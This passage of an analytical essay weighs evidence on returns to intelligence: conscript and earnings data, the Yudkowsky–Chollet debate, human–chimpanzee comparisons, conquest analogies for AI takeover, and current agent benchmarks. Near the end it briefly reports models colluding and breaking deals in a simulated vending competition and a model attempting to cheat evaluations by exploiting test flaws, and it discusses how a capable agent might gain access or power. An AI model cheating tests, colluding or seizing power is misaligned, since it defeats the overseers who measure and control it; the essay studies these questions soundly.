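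Finnish data show no plateau. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) used army test scores and tax records for men born between 1962 and 1974, with earnings measured at ages 35 to 45. Its graph closely resembles the Swedish one up to the top tenth of earners, where ability starts to rise faster instead of levelling off. The average man in the top 1 percent of earners scored at the 80th percentile on the test, 12 percentile points above the average man at the 90th percentile of earnings. Terviö also sorted the men by ability, which is the direction that matters for returns, and average earnings rose all the way up, again more steeply near the top.

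Terviö's paper is a first draft that he calls very preliminary, and he can't explain why the two countries differ. He suggests that they may separate earnings from investment income differently, or that future top earners in Sweden may have tried less hard on the test. The Finnish records replace each wage in the top 1 percent with a single typical value. This should make the relation look flatter at the top than it is, so the absence of a plateau is more convincing.

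*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* tested the popular idea that ability stops helping above an IQ of 100 or 120. It combined four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. People with higher ability in youth did better on most of the occupational, educational, health and social outcomes, and the relationship was usually close to linear. Where it curved, the curve was almost always too slight to matter in practice. Ability accounted for between 0.2 and 25.6 percent of the differences between people, depending on the outcome.

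In a Finnish study of inventors by Aghion and colleagues, which Terviö summarises, about 7 percent of the men with the highest score in the spatial part of the army test became inventors, compared with less than 1 percent of those below the median. A skeptic can accept these results and still say that intelligence explains only a modest part of success, but there is much less support for the claim that more intelligence stops helping somewhere within the human range.

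### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky begins his reply to Chollet by noting that Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster. He argues that it also could not have contained much machinery that other brains lack. Suppose a new mental faculty needed ten parts, each of which half the population carried. Only about one person in 1,000 would have all ten, since (1/2)^10 is 1/1,024. That is too rare for natural selection to favour the parts much. Complex machinery in a sexually reproducing species must therefore be nearly universal, and people differ mostly in details such as the size of the parts and whether some are faulty.

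This is a good argument against expecting any person to be born with a wholly new faculty. But it does not show that differences between people have only small effects, because small differences in shared machinery might still matter a great deal. If they do, the skeptics' data cover a wider range of ability than Yudkowsky allows.

A commenter called Carl, writing under a post at Econlib (2013), gives a simpler reason to think that the human range is narrow. Intelligence varies with brain size, and a brain with ten times as many neurons would be far outside the range seen in people. Many genetic variants also raise intelligence a little, and no one has all of them. A designer could therefore go well past the cleverest person just by increasing things that already vary. Carl was answering the economist Bryan Caplan, who had pointed out that people with high IQs do not make themselves cleverer,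 even when they spend their lives studying intelligence. Carl replied that people can't rewrite their own brains, whereas programmers can rewrite software.

Yudkowsky then argues that the cleverest human sets no limit on what is possible. People can build rockets even though the cleverest chimpanzee can't. A skeptic needs a further assumption to infer a limit on all minds from the variation among humans, and Yudkowsky asks for someone to state it.

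Finally, Yudkowsky gives a case where the same inference failed. No human, however gifted, could work out Go strategy alone and then beat the world's best players, but AlphaGo Zero did this in three days. He concludes that the limits of human talent are not, as a general rule, the limits of what a mind can do. Anyone who thinks the two limits are the same for general intelligence has to explain why it is an exception.

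Yudkowsky's example, AlphaGo Zero, refutes the claim that human genius marks the upper limit of ability, because the program far surpassed the best human player. But Chollet also claimed that being much cleverer does not bring much more control over one's circumstances. AlphaGo Zero had nothing to control except the board, so it doesn't test this claim. A skeptic can accept that ability can exceed human genius and still hold that the extra ability would achieve little.

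### What a narrow range does to a correlation

Range restriction is the statistical version of Yudkowsky's complaint. Let x be ability and y achievement, both measured in standard deviations across some wide population of minds. Suppose that the two are related by a straight line, plus a term e for luck and everything else:

y = ρx + e

Here ρ is the correlation in the wide population, and e, which is unrelated to ability, has variance 1 − ρ². Now select a group whose abilities are more alike, so that their standard deviation is only u times the original. Ability contributes ρ²u² to the variance of achievement in this group, less than before, while luck contributes as much as ever. The correlation within the group is

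r = uρ / √(1 − ρ² + u²ρ²)

If ρ is 0.6 and the spread of ability is half the original, r is about 0.35. Yudkowsky thinks humans occupy far less than half of the range. If the correlation across all minds were 0.9 and human abilities had a tenth of the full spread, the correlation among people would be about 0.2. Anyone who studied only people might then conclude that intelligence hardly matters.

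But returns to intelligence are a slope, not a correlation. The slope is the covariance of ability and achievement divided by the variance of ability. In the selected group this is ρu²/u² = ρ, the same as in the wide population. The narrow range makes achievement harder to predict from ability, but it doesn't change how much achievement rises with ability on average.

A narrower range of ability makes the estimate of the slope less precise. Halving the spread of ability doubles the standard error, so a study needs four times as many people for the same precision. This is not a great obstacle for studies that use a national register. Terviö, for example, had test scores for 476,000 men before he narrowed the sample.

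Range restriction is therefore a weaker objection than proponents sometimes suppose. It answers the claim that intelligence must be unimportant because it correlates only modestly with success, but it doesn't undermine a measurement of the slope of success against ability among people, provided that the relation is a straight line and the sample was selected on ability alone. The slope must also reflect what ability causes, which is why comparisons between brothers are valuable.

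### Leaders need more than intelligence

Samples of leaders violate the condition about selection, because people become leaders by succeeding. If ten independent and equally important qualities, including intelligence, decided who rises to the top, the people in the top 0.1 percent overall would average only about +1.1σ in each quality. They would not be geniuses, even though more intelligence would have improved anyone's chances by the same amount at every level. Barak and Edelman's expectation of +3σ makes sense only if intelligence almost entirely determines who rises to the top.

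Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2014), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, compared Swedish chief executives with the rest of the male population on cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height at 18. The heads of large companies were in the top 5 percent on these traits but in the top 0.2 percent for pay. On a bell curve, the top 0.2 percent begins at about +2.9σ. If pay and intelligence were linearly related with a correlation of 0.3, men at that level of pay would average about +0.87σ in intelligence. The heads of large firms in Barak and Edelman's table average +0.85σ. A steady but moderate benefit from intelligence would produce scores like these, so there is no need to suppose that the benefit stops.

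In the later version, Adams and colleagues found that chief executives differ from people in other highly skilled professions mainly in non-cognitive ability. Dal Bó and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the army's leadership scores, which come from an interview with a psychologist and cover social maturity, energy, intensity and emotional stability. Academics did well on the cognitive test but poorly on leadership, where chief executives and mayors scored higher. According to Science Norway's *The people who become CEOs aren’t necessarily the smartest in the company*, a large company often has more than a hundred people below its head who score higher on the qualities associated with managers but never get the job.

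Some able people also choose other work. In Swedish towns that pay their mayors more relative to local earnings, the politicians at the top of party lists have higher cognitive scores. Relative pay that is one standard deviation higher goes with scores that are 0.19 standard deviations higher. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that leaders' scores depend partly on who wants to lead.

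Selection of this kind also distorts any study that looks only at leaders. A chief executive with an ordinary test score probably reached the top through some other advantage, such as charm, contacts or luck. Among chief executives, those with lower scores will therefore tend to have more of these other advantages, which will make intelligence look less useful than it was for getting the job.

Chess is a similar case, and there nobody doubts that thinking decides the result. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) reports that the former world champion Garry Kasparov once scored 135 on an IQ test. Roughly one person in a hundred scores that high (about +2.3σ). By the standard that Barak and Edelman apply to chief executives, mental ability would not be the key to chess either. More plausibly, an IQ test measures only part of the mental ability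 that chess requires.

Barak and Edelman expect this criticism. They accept that intelligence is more than IQ, but argue that AI systems' main advantage would be processing large amounts of information quickly, and that IQ is a reasonable measure of this ability in people. Yudkowsky is describing a mind that exceeds people in every cognitive talent, "not just the mathy parts". If those talents include leadership and persuasion, the modest IQs of leaders are weak evidence against his view. The Swedish data would be more relevant to an AI system that was brilliant at analysis but ordinary with people, because they suggest that such a system might end up working for someone else. Army tests can't show which kind of system engineers will build.

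### Beyond the cleverest person

Even a perfectly measured slope describes only the range of ability in the data. Compare a straight line, y = x, with a curve that levels off, y = 5·tanh(x/5). The function tanh rises almost in a straight line at first and then bends towards 1, so this curve never exceeds 5. Let x be the number of standard deviations above the human average:

| Ability, x | Straight line, y = x | Levelling curve, y = 5·tanh(x/5) |
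|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.69 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.82 |
| 20 | 20 | 5.00 |

The two differ by 0.3 at +3σ, a score that only about one person in 700 exceeds, and by a factor of four at +20σ. No IQ test could give a score of +20σ, because the scale comes from ranking people against one another, but the example only requires a point far outside the human range.

A large enough study could distinguish these two curves. If the correlation between ability and achievement is 0.3, the effects of luck and other traits have a standard deviation of about 3.2 on the scale in the table. Detecting a gap of 0.3 despite that much noise would take about 400 people at +3σ and a test that measured them accurately. A national register might supply that many people. But the curve y = 10·tanh(x/10) bends later and is within 0.1 of the straight line at +3σ. Detecting that difference would take more than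 5,000 people at that level, and at +20σ this curve still reaches only half the height of the line. However many people a study includes, some other curve will fit the data as well as the straight line does and bend just beyond the most able person in the study.

This is a better objection to Chollet than range restriction, because it applies even when the slope among people is known exactly. He can't infer from human lives that a mind far above the human range would gain little power. Even if the Swedish plateau turned out to be a real flattening of returns, it wouldn't support that conclusion without a reason to think the curve stays flat further up.

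The objection limits proponents just as much. They can't extend Terviö's steepening line to an AI, and the finding that ability keeps helping at an IQ of 130 is no evidence that it would keep helping at the equivalent of 400. Yudkowsky does not always respect this limit. In the same reply to Chollet, he describes a game in which Kasparov, playing alone, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum with guidance from four chess masters. He takes this as a sign that one slightly more talented mind can defeat a thousand times as much brain matter. But the game compares people with each other, in a closed world, so it is no better evidence than von Neumann's career of what a much larger mind could do.

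Human data are most useful for predicting systems just above the human range. At +4σ the levelling curve in the table gives 3.3 and the straight line gives 4, a small gap compared with the effects of luck. People who disagree completely about superintelligence could therefore make similar predictions about a system only a little cleverer than the cleverest person. Both sides should expect it to have an advantage but to lose fairly often to rivals with more money, better contacts or better luck.

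Such a system might still differ from a clever person in ways that IQ scores don't reflect, since it could run much faster or in thousands of copies. People vary little in how fast they think, and none of them can be copied, so the records of Swedish and Finnish conscripts give neither side a basis for extrapolating the effects of speed or numbers. Barak agrees with Chollet about geniuses but accepts that simulating a larger and faster population of average people would speed up scientific discovery.

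## Humans, chimpanzees and the culture objection

Proponents compare humans with chimpanzees because people differ too little from one another to show what a much greater mind could do. Chollet complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its holders almost supernatural control over their surroundings. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky wrote that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view.

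Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The human brain is a modest modification of the chimpanzee brain. It is three or four times as large, but has the same main parts.
2. Humans have vastly more power over the world than chimpanzees do.
3. The difference in brains is the main cause of the difference in power.
4. An AI could exceed people by as much as people exceed chimpanzees, and a second step of that size would bring a comparable gain in power.

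It follows that such an AI would have the kind of power over people that people have over chimpanzees. Hardly anyone disputes the first two premises. The culture objection denies the third. A skeptic who accepts the third can still deny the fourth by arguing that a step like this happens only once.

### The same brains with more knowledge

Barak and Edelman point out that human brains are no larger than those of our hunter-gatherer ancestors, and may be slightly smaller. Yet by their rough figures, the Scientific Revolution led to a 10,000-fold increase in economic output and a trillion-fold increase in the distances we can measure. Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he had more earlier work to build on. In their view, humans' advantage over chimpanzees in passing on knowledge is arguably more significant than their advantage in individual intelligence.

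Biologists call this process cumulative culture. Each generation keeps what earlier ones learned and adds improvements, until the group has technologies that no single person could have invented. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* describes laboratory experiments in which chains of volunteers improve paper airplanes or baskets. The designs can improve even when nobody understands why a change works, as long as people copy the successful ones. This supports the skeptics because it means a technology can be far more ingenious than any of the people who developed it.

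But humans' large gains in power over 10,000 years with unchanged brains show only that something besides brains can increase power. Chimpanzees have not built cities in that time. Yudkowsky calls this "a joint causal dependency", meaning that science needed both human intelligence and a way to accumulate knowledge. If power is the product of the two, the question of which contributed more has no answer.

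### Children and apes on the same tests

If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, young children should outperform apes on every kind of task. If humans instead have a special talent for learning from others, children should lead mainly on social tasks. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these predictions on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans, with three to five hours of tests for each participant. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward as it moved, comparing quantities and reaching for a reward with a stick. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and solving a problem after watching a demonstration.

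Children and chimpanzees both succeeded on about 68 percent of the physical trials, and orangutans on about 59 percent. On the social trials, children succeeded about 74 percent of the time and the two ape species 33 to 36 percent.

This finding fits the culture objection well, but the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were toddlers whose brains were still developing. Some of an adult human's lead in physical reasoning might therefore come from brain development rather than culture. The experimenters were also human, which may have helped the children on the social tasks.

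Dean, Kendal and colleagues tested accumulation more directly in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*. They gave groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, and three- and four-year-old children a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the last: sliding a door, pressing a button to slide it further, and turning a dial to slide it further still. Each stage gave a better reward: carrot, then apple, then grapes for the animals, and increasingly attractive stickers for the children.

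| Participants | Time with the box | Got as far as stage 2 | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 children in eight groups | 2.5 hours | 4 | 15 |
| 33 chimpanzees in four groups | 30 hours | 4 | 1 |
| One group of about 20 capuchins | 53 hours | 2 | 0 |

In four further groups of chimpanzees, the researchers trained one female to complete all three stages, but her companions did little better. The children taught one another, with instructions such as "push that button there", and gave away rewards 215 times, while the chimpanzees and capuchins did neither. All 15 children who reached stage 3 had received instruction or gifts or had mostly copied others. Seven of the eight who failed the first stage had received no instruction or gifts and had not mostly copied others.

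AFP's *Is sharing the key to advanced society?* (2012) quotes commentators, including the anthropologist Clark Barrett, who warn that "unmeasured third variables" could explain these differences. Dean and colleagues consider this unlikely. They argue that the learner's own ability can't explain the help, because it came from other children. But an eager child might both attract more help and learn faster. The 15 successful children also came from only five groups, so they are not 15 independent pieces of evidence.

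The primatologist Victoria Horner told National Geographic, in *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, that the results don't show that chimpanzees lack cumulative culture altogether. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) found that chimpanzees could learn from others a skill they had failed to work out alone. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* discusses Christophe Boesch's argument that wild chimpanzees built up their techniques for cracking nuts and extracting honey over generations, although nobody observed this history directly. The human advantage may therefore be one of degree.

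### One threshold or many steps

Proponents reply that the capacity for culture is itself cognitive. Dean and colleagues' chimpanzees had an expert in their group and still learned little from her, so the main limit was their own ability to learn. This reply defends the third premise, provided that "the difference in brains" includes talents for imitation, language and teaching. The fourth premise remains open to the objection, because the ability to accumulate knowledge might be a threshold that humans have already crossed.

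A toy model shows what such a threshold would look like. Let K be a group's knowledge. Each generation retains a fraction r of it, makes new discoveries by building on it in proportion g, and works out an amount a from scratch:

next K = (r + g)·K + a

If r + g is below 1, forgetting eventually cancels out discovery and knowledge levels off at a/(1 − r − g), which is 50a when r + g = 0.98. If r + g is 1.02, knowledge grows without limit and reaches about 138,000a after 400 generations, or about 10,000 years. A slight mental difference that moves r + g from just below 1 to just above it could thus separate a species with a few traditions from one with a space programme.

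In the model, further improvement still helps after a group crosses the threshold. A group at 1.06 would eventually leave a group at 1.02 far behind, but it would take 18 generations, or more than four centuries for people, just to double its relative lead. An AI system might complete a cycle of learning, discovery and copying in days if its discoveries did not depend on slow experiments. Better memory alone would soon stop helping, however, because retention cannot exceed 100%.

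Yudkowsky allows that going from no sharing of knowledge to 1 percent of perfect sharing might raise a civilization's output far more than going from 1 percent to 99 percent. But he asks why such large gains followed the printing press if language was the only threshold that mattered. He also doubts that people are close to the limit of sharing knowledge, since they must educate every child from the beginning, while AI systems could copy skills directly.

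Barak and Edelman compare the human threshold to universality in computing. Once a simple machine passes a certain level of complexity, it can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Beyond that level, the resources of the whole system matter more than the sophistication of each part. Yudkowsky answers that an immortal person with endless paper could simulate John von Neumann's brain by hand and still not understand linear algebra. Universality covers only what a system can compute eventually, and time is limited in a contest for power.

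The comparison with chimpanzees also leaves out the possibility of catching up. Yudkowsky observes that poorer countries can grow quickly by importing knowledge from richer ones, whereas chimpanzees never received the genetic changes that improved human brains. People could read an AI's discoveries and might use them to keep up, but they could not easily copy improvements to the way it thinks. How far an AI would pull ahead therefore depends partly on whether its advantage lay in knowledge it could explain to people or in abilities it could not pass on.

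### What growing brains imply

Yudkowsky also looks for returns to intelligence within our own lineage. Three million years ago, our ancestors and their close relatives had brains of about 450 cubic centimetres. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives about 1,350 to 1,500 for modern humans and Neanderthals. His 2013 argument goes from this growth to the value of thinking in four steps:

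- Brains are expensive. Ours uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to muscles or the immune system.
- Natural selection balances these uses, so that a little extra energy does about as much for reproduction in the brain as it would elsewhere.
- Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 percent of the body's energy. If additional thinking were of little use, selection would favour a smaller brain, just as someone whose rooms are already bright enough saves money by buying efficient bulbs.
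- Brains grew instead. Better mental "software" must therefore have made extra brain tissue more valuable, and the extra thinking must have repaid its cost in descendants.

How much this proves depends on how quickly returns diminish. Let x be the energy spent on the brain, e the efficiency of its software and c the cost of each unit of energy. If the benefit is ln(ex), the benefit minus the cost cx is greatest at x = 1/c, so better software leaves the best brain size unchanged. If the benefit is 2√(ex), the best size is x = e/c², so software that is four times as efficient makes the best size four times as large.

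Growing brains are evidence against returns that diminish as fast as a logarithm, but they don't show that returns rise steadily with size, because returns could diminish more slowly, as they do on a square-root curve. Extra tissue became more valuable as the software improved. Yudkowsky accepts that the record provides very little evidence about the effect of enlarging a brain without changing its software.

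The conclusion also depends on c. If richer food had made energy easier to get and cut c to a quarter of its earlier value, brains would have quadrupled even with logarithmic returns. Brain growth was also not universal. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human relative that lived in Indonesia until about 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres. Yudkowsky himself thinks there has been no strong selection for larger brains in very recent evolutionary history, though the difficulty of giving birth to large-headed children might be part of the reason.

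Selection may also have focused increasingly on intelligence. If so, steady progress could hide the fact that improvements were getting harder to find. Yudkowsky replies with a result from population genetics. A mutation that increases its carriers' reproduction by a fraction s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through a population of size N, and needs about 2·ln(N)/s generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage takes about 875 generations to spread. One with a 0.03 percent advantage would take 87,500 and would almost always disappear first. Each of the mutations that built the human brain must therefore have brought a worthwhile benefit.

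Those benefits came in the form of more descendants, however, which is the weakest point in the inference. Someone slightly cleverer than the neighbours might win more mates or allies without being any better at surviving a drought. An arms race of this kind could enlarge brains for a million years while adding little to anyone's power over the world. Yudkowsky agrees that sexual selection would inflate the apparent returns to intelligence, and says we should lower our estimates to the extent that it occurred.

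*Why did the human brain size evolve?* offers some evidence against rivalry as the main cause of brain expansion. Its model produces brains and bodies of human size when 60 percent of the challenges people face are ecological, 30 percent are cooperative and 10 percent involve competition between groups. But the modellers chose these percentages to match the known sizes, and they know of little data that could test them. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, model the possibility that culture drove the expansion. In that case, bigger brains may have been useful largely because there was more to learn from other people, and we can't use fossils to separate returns to intelligence from returns to culture.

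### One case with many differences

Humans differ from chimpanzees in reasoning, language, hands, lifespan and population size, and these differences developed together and only once. If the human advantage is the product of these five factors, we have one equation with five unknowns. Measuring the total more accurately would not show how much of it came from intelligence.

A single case can still refute a sweeping claim. Suppose a gap as large as the one between humans and chimpanzees had a 10 percent chance of arising if intelligence never brings much power, but a 90 percent chance both if returns keep rising above the human level and if they flatten at that level. The gap would then favor either of the last two hypotheses over the first by nine to one, but it would not help decide between those two, which are the ones proponents and most skeptics disagree about.

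Proponents need a further argument to choose between those two. Yudkowsky says that we know of no reason for the curve to bend just above the human level, and that it would be strange if such a young species had already crossed every important threshold. This is a reasonable starting point, since civilization arose very quickly by evolutionary standards, and the first species able to build one would probably be barely clever enough to do it. But the argument is better support for the existence of cleverer minds than for the claim that they would gain as much power over us as we gained over chimpanzees.

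### Cortés and Pizarro

The human rise to dominance happened once, but small forces have overthrown large states several times. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men, although an army of many thousands was camped nearby. Some proponents conclude that a newcomer can take over a society without starting with comparable resources. The Spaniards had better weapons, knew about earlier conquests and exploited local quarrels, but they did not have better brains, so an AI might not need to be vastly more intelligent than people to do the same.

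Skeptics answer that the Spanish owed much of their success to disease and local allies. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the emperor Cuitláhuac. Most of the army that besieged the city came from Tlaxcala and other enemies of the Aztecs, who had their own reasons for wanting it to fall. The Incas had just fought a civil war over who would succeed an emperor who had probably died in an epidemic.

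The epidemics helped the Spaniards through luck rather than skill. The alliances are more useful to proponents, because a weak party can become strong by recruiting other people's enemies. But the two sides had equally good brains, so the conquests can't measure returns to intelligence. They show that with the right weapons, information and timing, a takeover sometimes needs few soldiers.

Conquistadors such as Cortés are also famous because they succeeded. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, hoping to repeat what Cortés had done, but only four of them reached Mexico City, eight years later.

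## Today's AI systems and the "not yet agents" objection

Today's AI systems ought to be better evidence about returns to intelligence than chimpanzees or conquistadors, because engineers make them more capable every few months and anyone can see what changes as a result. Skeptics point out that the world has changed little compared with the systems' test scores. Proponents reply that these systems are not yet agents, meaning that they can't pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own actions and recover from errors.

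### Passing exams and doing the job

In a set of slides, Narayanan cites a study in which AI passed the bar exam, but notes that lawyers don't answer exam questions all day. He says test scores can overstate usefulness because a system that can do something may not do it reliably, and because a test may not measure what people think it measures.

In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis announced GDPx, a test intended to be closer to real work. It gives AI agents up to eight hours for each task in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. In the finance tasks, an agent has to find what it needs among thousands of files. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12 percent of the tasks, and every model scored zero in law. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5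 and GPT-6 Astra, so both may be somewhat more able than their results suggest. The tasks came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies, which gives them a commercial reason to write tasks that current models fail.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor explain the gap between tests and outcomes by dividing intelligence into capability, what a system can do, and power, the ability to change one's environment. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the passage in which they use this division to deny that "superintelligent" AI would make human labour superfluous. If one copy of a model answers questions in a browser and another has access to a company's bank account, the two have the same capability, but the second has more power because somebody decided to give it that access.

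In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, and that they should. A system can't remove such limits by improving its own design. They mention air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

Proponents can object that people sometimes gain power without being granted it, as Cortés did when he took Mexico. A capable enough agent might persuade people to give it access, pay them for it or take it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability can lead to power, but they think people can prevent this and that doing so isn't especially hard.

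Their argument also limits how skeptics can use AI's failures as evidence. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, they became more receptive to the idea of AI as a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor told them they might have misunderstood the idea. The two expect gradual effects however fast AI improves, so a poor model doesn't support their view. By the same reasoning, zero scores on law tasks are not evidence of low returns to intelligence. Under all three curves, a system that is bad at law could achieve nothing in law. Skeptics need cases in which ability clearly rose but outcomes did not improve with it.

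### More code, but few extra releases

Software is the best place to look for such a case, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code while someone types; interactive agents, which write and edit code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone until it is finished.

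Developers who adopt AI may differ from those who don't, so the researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. They also checked that the two groups had been following similar trends, and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. These are good precautions, but developers who adopt a tool just before starting a big project could still distort the result.

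| Stage of production | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps appeared overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings and downloads, did not increase in any of the four. Either the additional apps were poor or people had not found them yet, and the data don't show which.

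The explanation Demirer and colleagues favour is that people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and 0.25 is low. A simplified version of their model shows what it implies. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it, both starting at 1, and give them equal weight:

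output = (½·X⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If H stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, tripling it raises output by 24 percent, and no amount of code raises it by more than 26 percent.

This capped curve comes from a market in which ability rose sharply, so it is much better evidence for the skeptics than a failed exam. But the cap depends on H. If AI also tripled the amount of reviewing, output would triple. Proponents can say that the study measured a tool in the middle of a human process, and that an agent that could run the whole process would not have to wait for people. That answer works for reviewing but less well for the app stores, where the customers would still be human.

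### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, put its agent Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, opened the shop on April 1, 2026, with $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices, interviewed applicants and hired staff. The experiment is useful because Andon Labs supplied the money, the premises and the permission to act, which are some of the complementary inputs an AI system would otherwise be short of.

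After about five months, the shop had taken in about $20,000 and just over $60,000 was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Running the AI cost about as much as the shop took in. The shop was earning about $4,000 a month, and its rent was $7,500 a month. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports a loss of $62,000 after four months. That loss is inconsistent with the remaining balance reported by etailment unless it includes costs that Andon Labs paid from elsewhere. Someone may have confused the money lost with the money left.

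Many of Luna's mistakes were basic management errors. The shop charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* describes an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and recommended dismissing the employee only after Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for the rules. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says that agents often fail to act unless someone prompts them directly.

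Customers can also exploit an AI manager. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes an earlier AI-run vending machine that went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated it into giving away all its stock.

The shop's losses are hard to interpret because many new shops lose money and nobody gave a human manager the same premises and budget. Luna's generosity may also come more from how Anthropic trained Claude to treat people than from a lack of ability, since Petersson mentions tests in which more ruthless models made more profit.

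A simulation by the same company allows a rough comparison with people. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the test, in which an agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would finish with about $63,000. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in an August 2026 version, three models ran competing machines and the best, Claude Opus 5, averaged $11,182. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because competition pushes prices down and the human figure is an estimate, not a result from someone playing.

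### What the proponents' discount claims

Proponents accept that exam-passing systems have changed the world less than people might have expected from their scores. They discount this evidence because they think a system that answers questions but can't pursue a goal for weeks doesn't show how much intelligence helps an agent. In *The Three AI Pills*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Jack Gallagher's suggestion to think less about intelligence and more about how long a task an AI can complete, because a lot of work requires both intelligence and persistent drudgery. If achievement is the product of the two, a brilliant system that can barely persist at a task will achieve almost nothing.

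Some arithmetic shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, counting the length of the task in the time a skilled person would need. If it completes half of all tasks of length h, its chance of completing a task of length t is

2^(−t/h)

| Length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time | One working day (8 hours) | One week (40 hours) | One month (160 hours) |
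|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 minutes | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 214 minutes | 21% | 0.04% | almost 0 |
| 16 hours | 71% | 18% | 0.1% |
| 160 hours | 97% | 84% | 50% |

In this model, an agent that can handle two days of work almost never completes a month-long project, and one ten times as persistent completes half of them. If starting a company or seizing power takes months of coordinated work, we'd see hardly any sign of high returns to intelligence until agents could persist for nearly that long. The absence of such signs would then have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

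The model is an exaggeration, because real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, and people can step in. Luna kept a shop open for five months despite forgetting its own rules. But the model clearly implies that AI systems' power should increase as they become better agents, and proponents could have said so before any of the recent results.

The objection becomes circular if proponents take every disappointing result as proof that the system was not really an agent. "Agent" would then just mean "something that succeeds", and no result could count against the objection. Proponents need a measure of agency that doesn't depend on how much power a system has gained.

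### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provides the best-known measure. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give AI models the same tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes those people, that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long the model can keep running.

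METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is more than 270 times GPT-4's time horizon, or about eight doublings in three years.

METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was then using, and in March 2026 it corrected its method in a way that cut recent values by up to 20 percent. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the researchers treated the model's attempts to cheat by exploiting flaws in the tests. They detected such attempts more often than with any other public model they had evaluated on the same setup. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the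 published summary.

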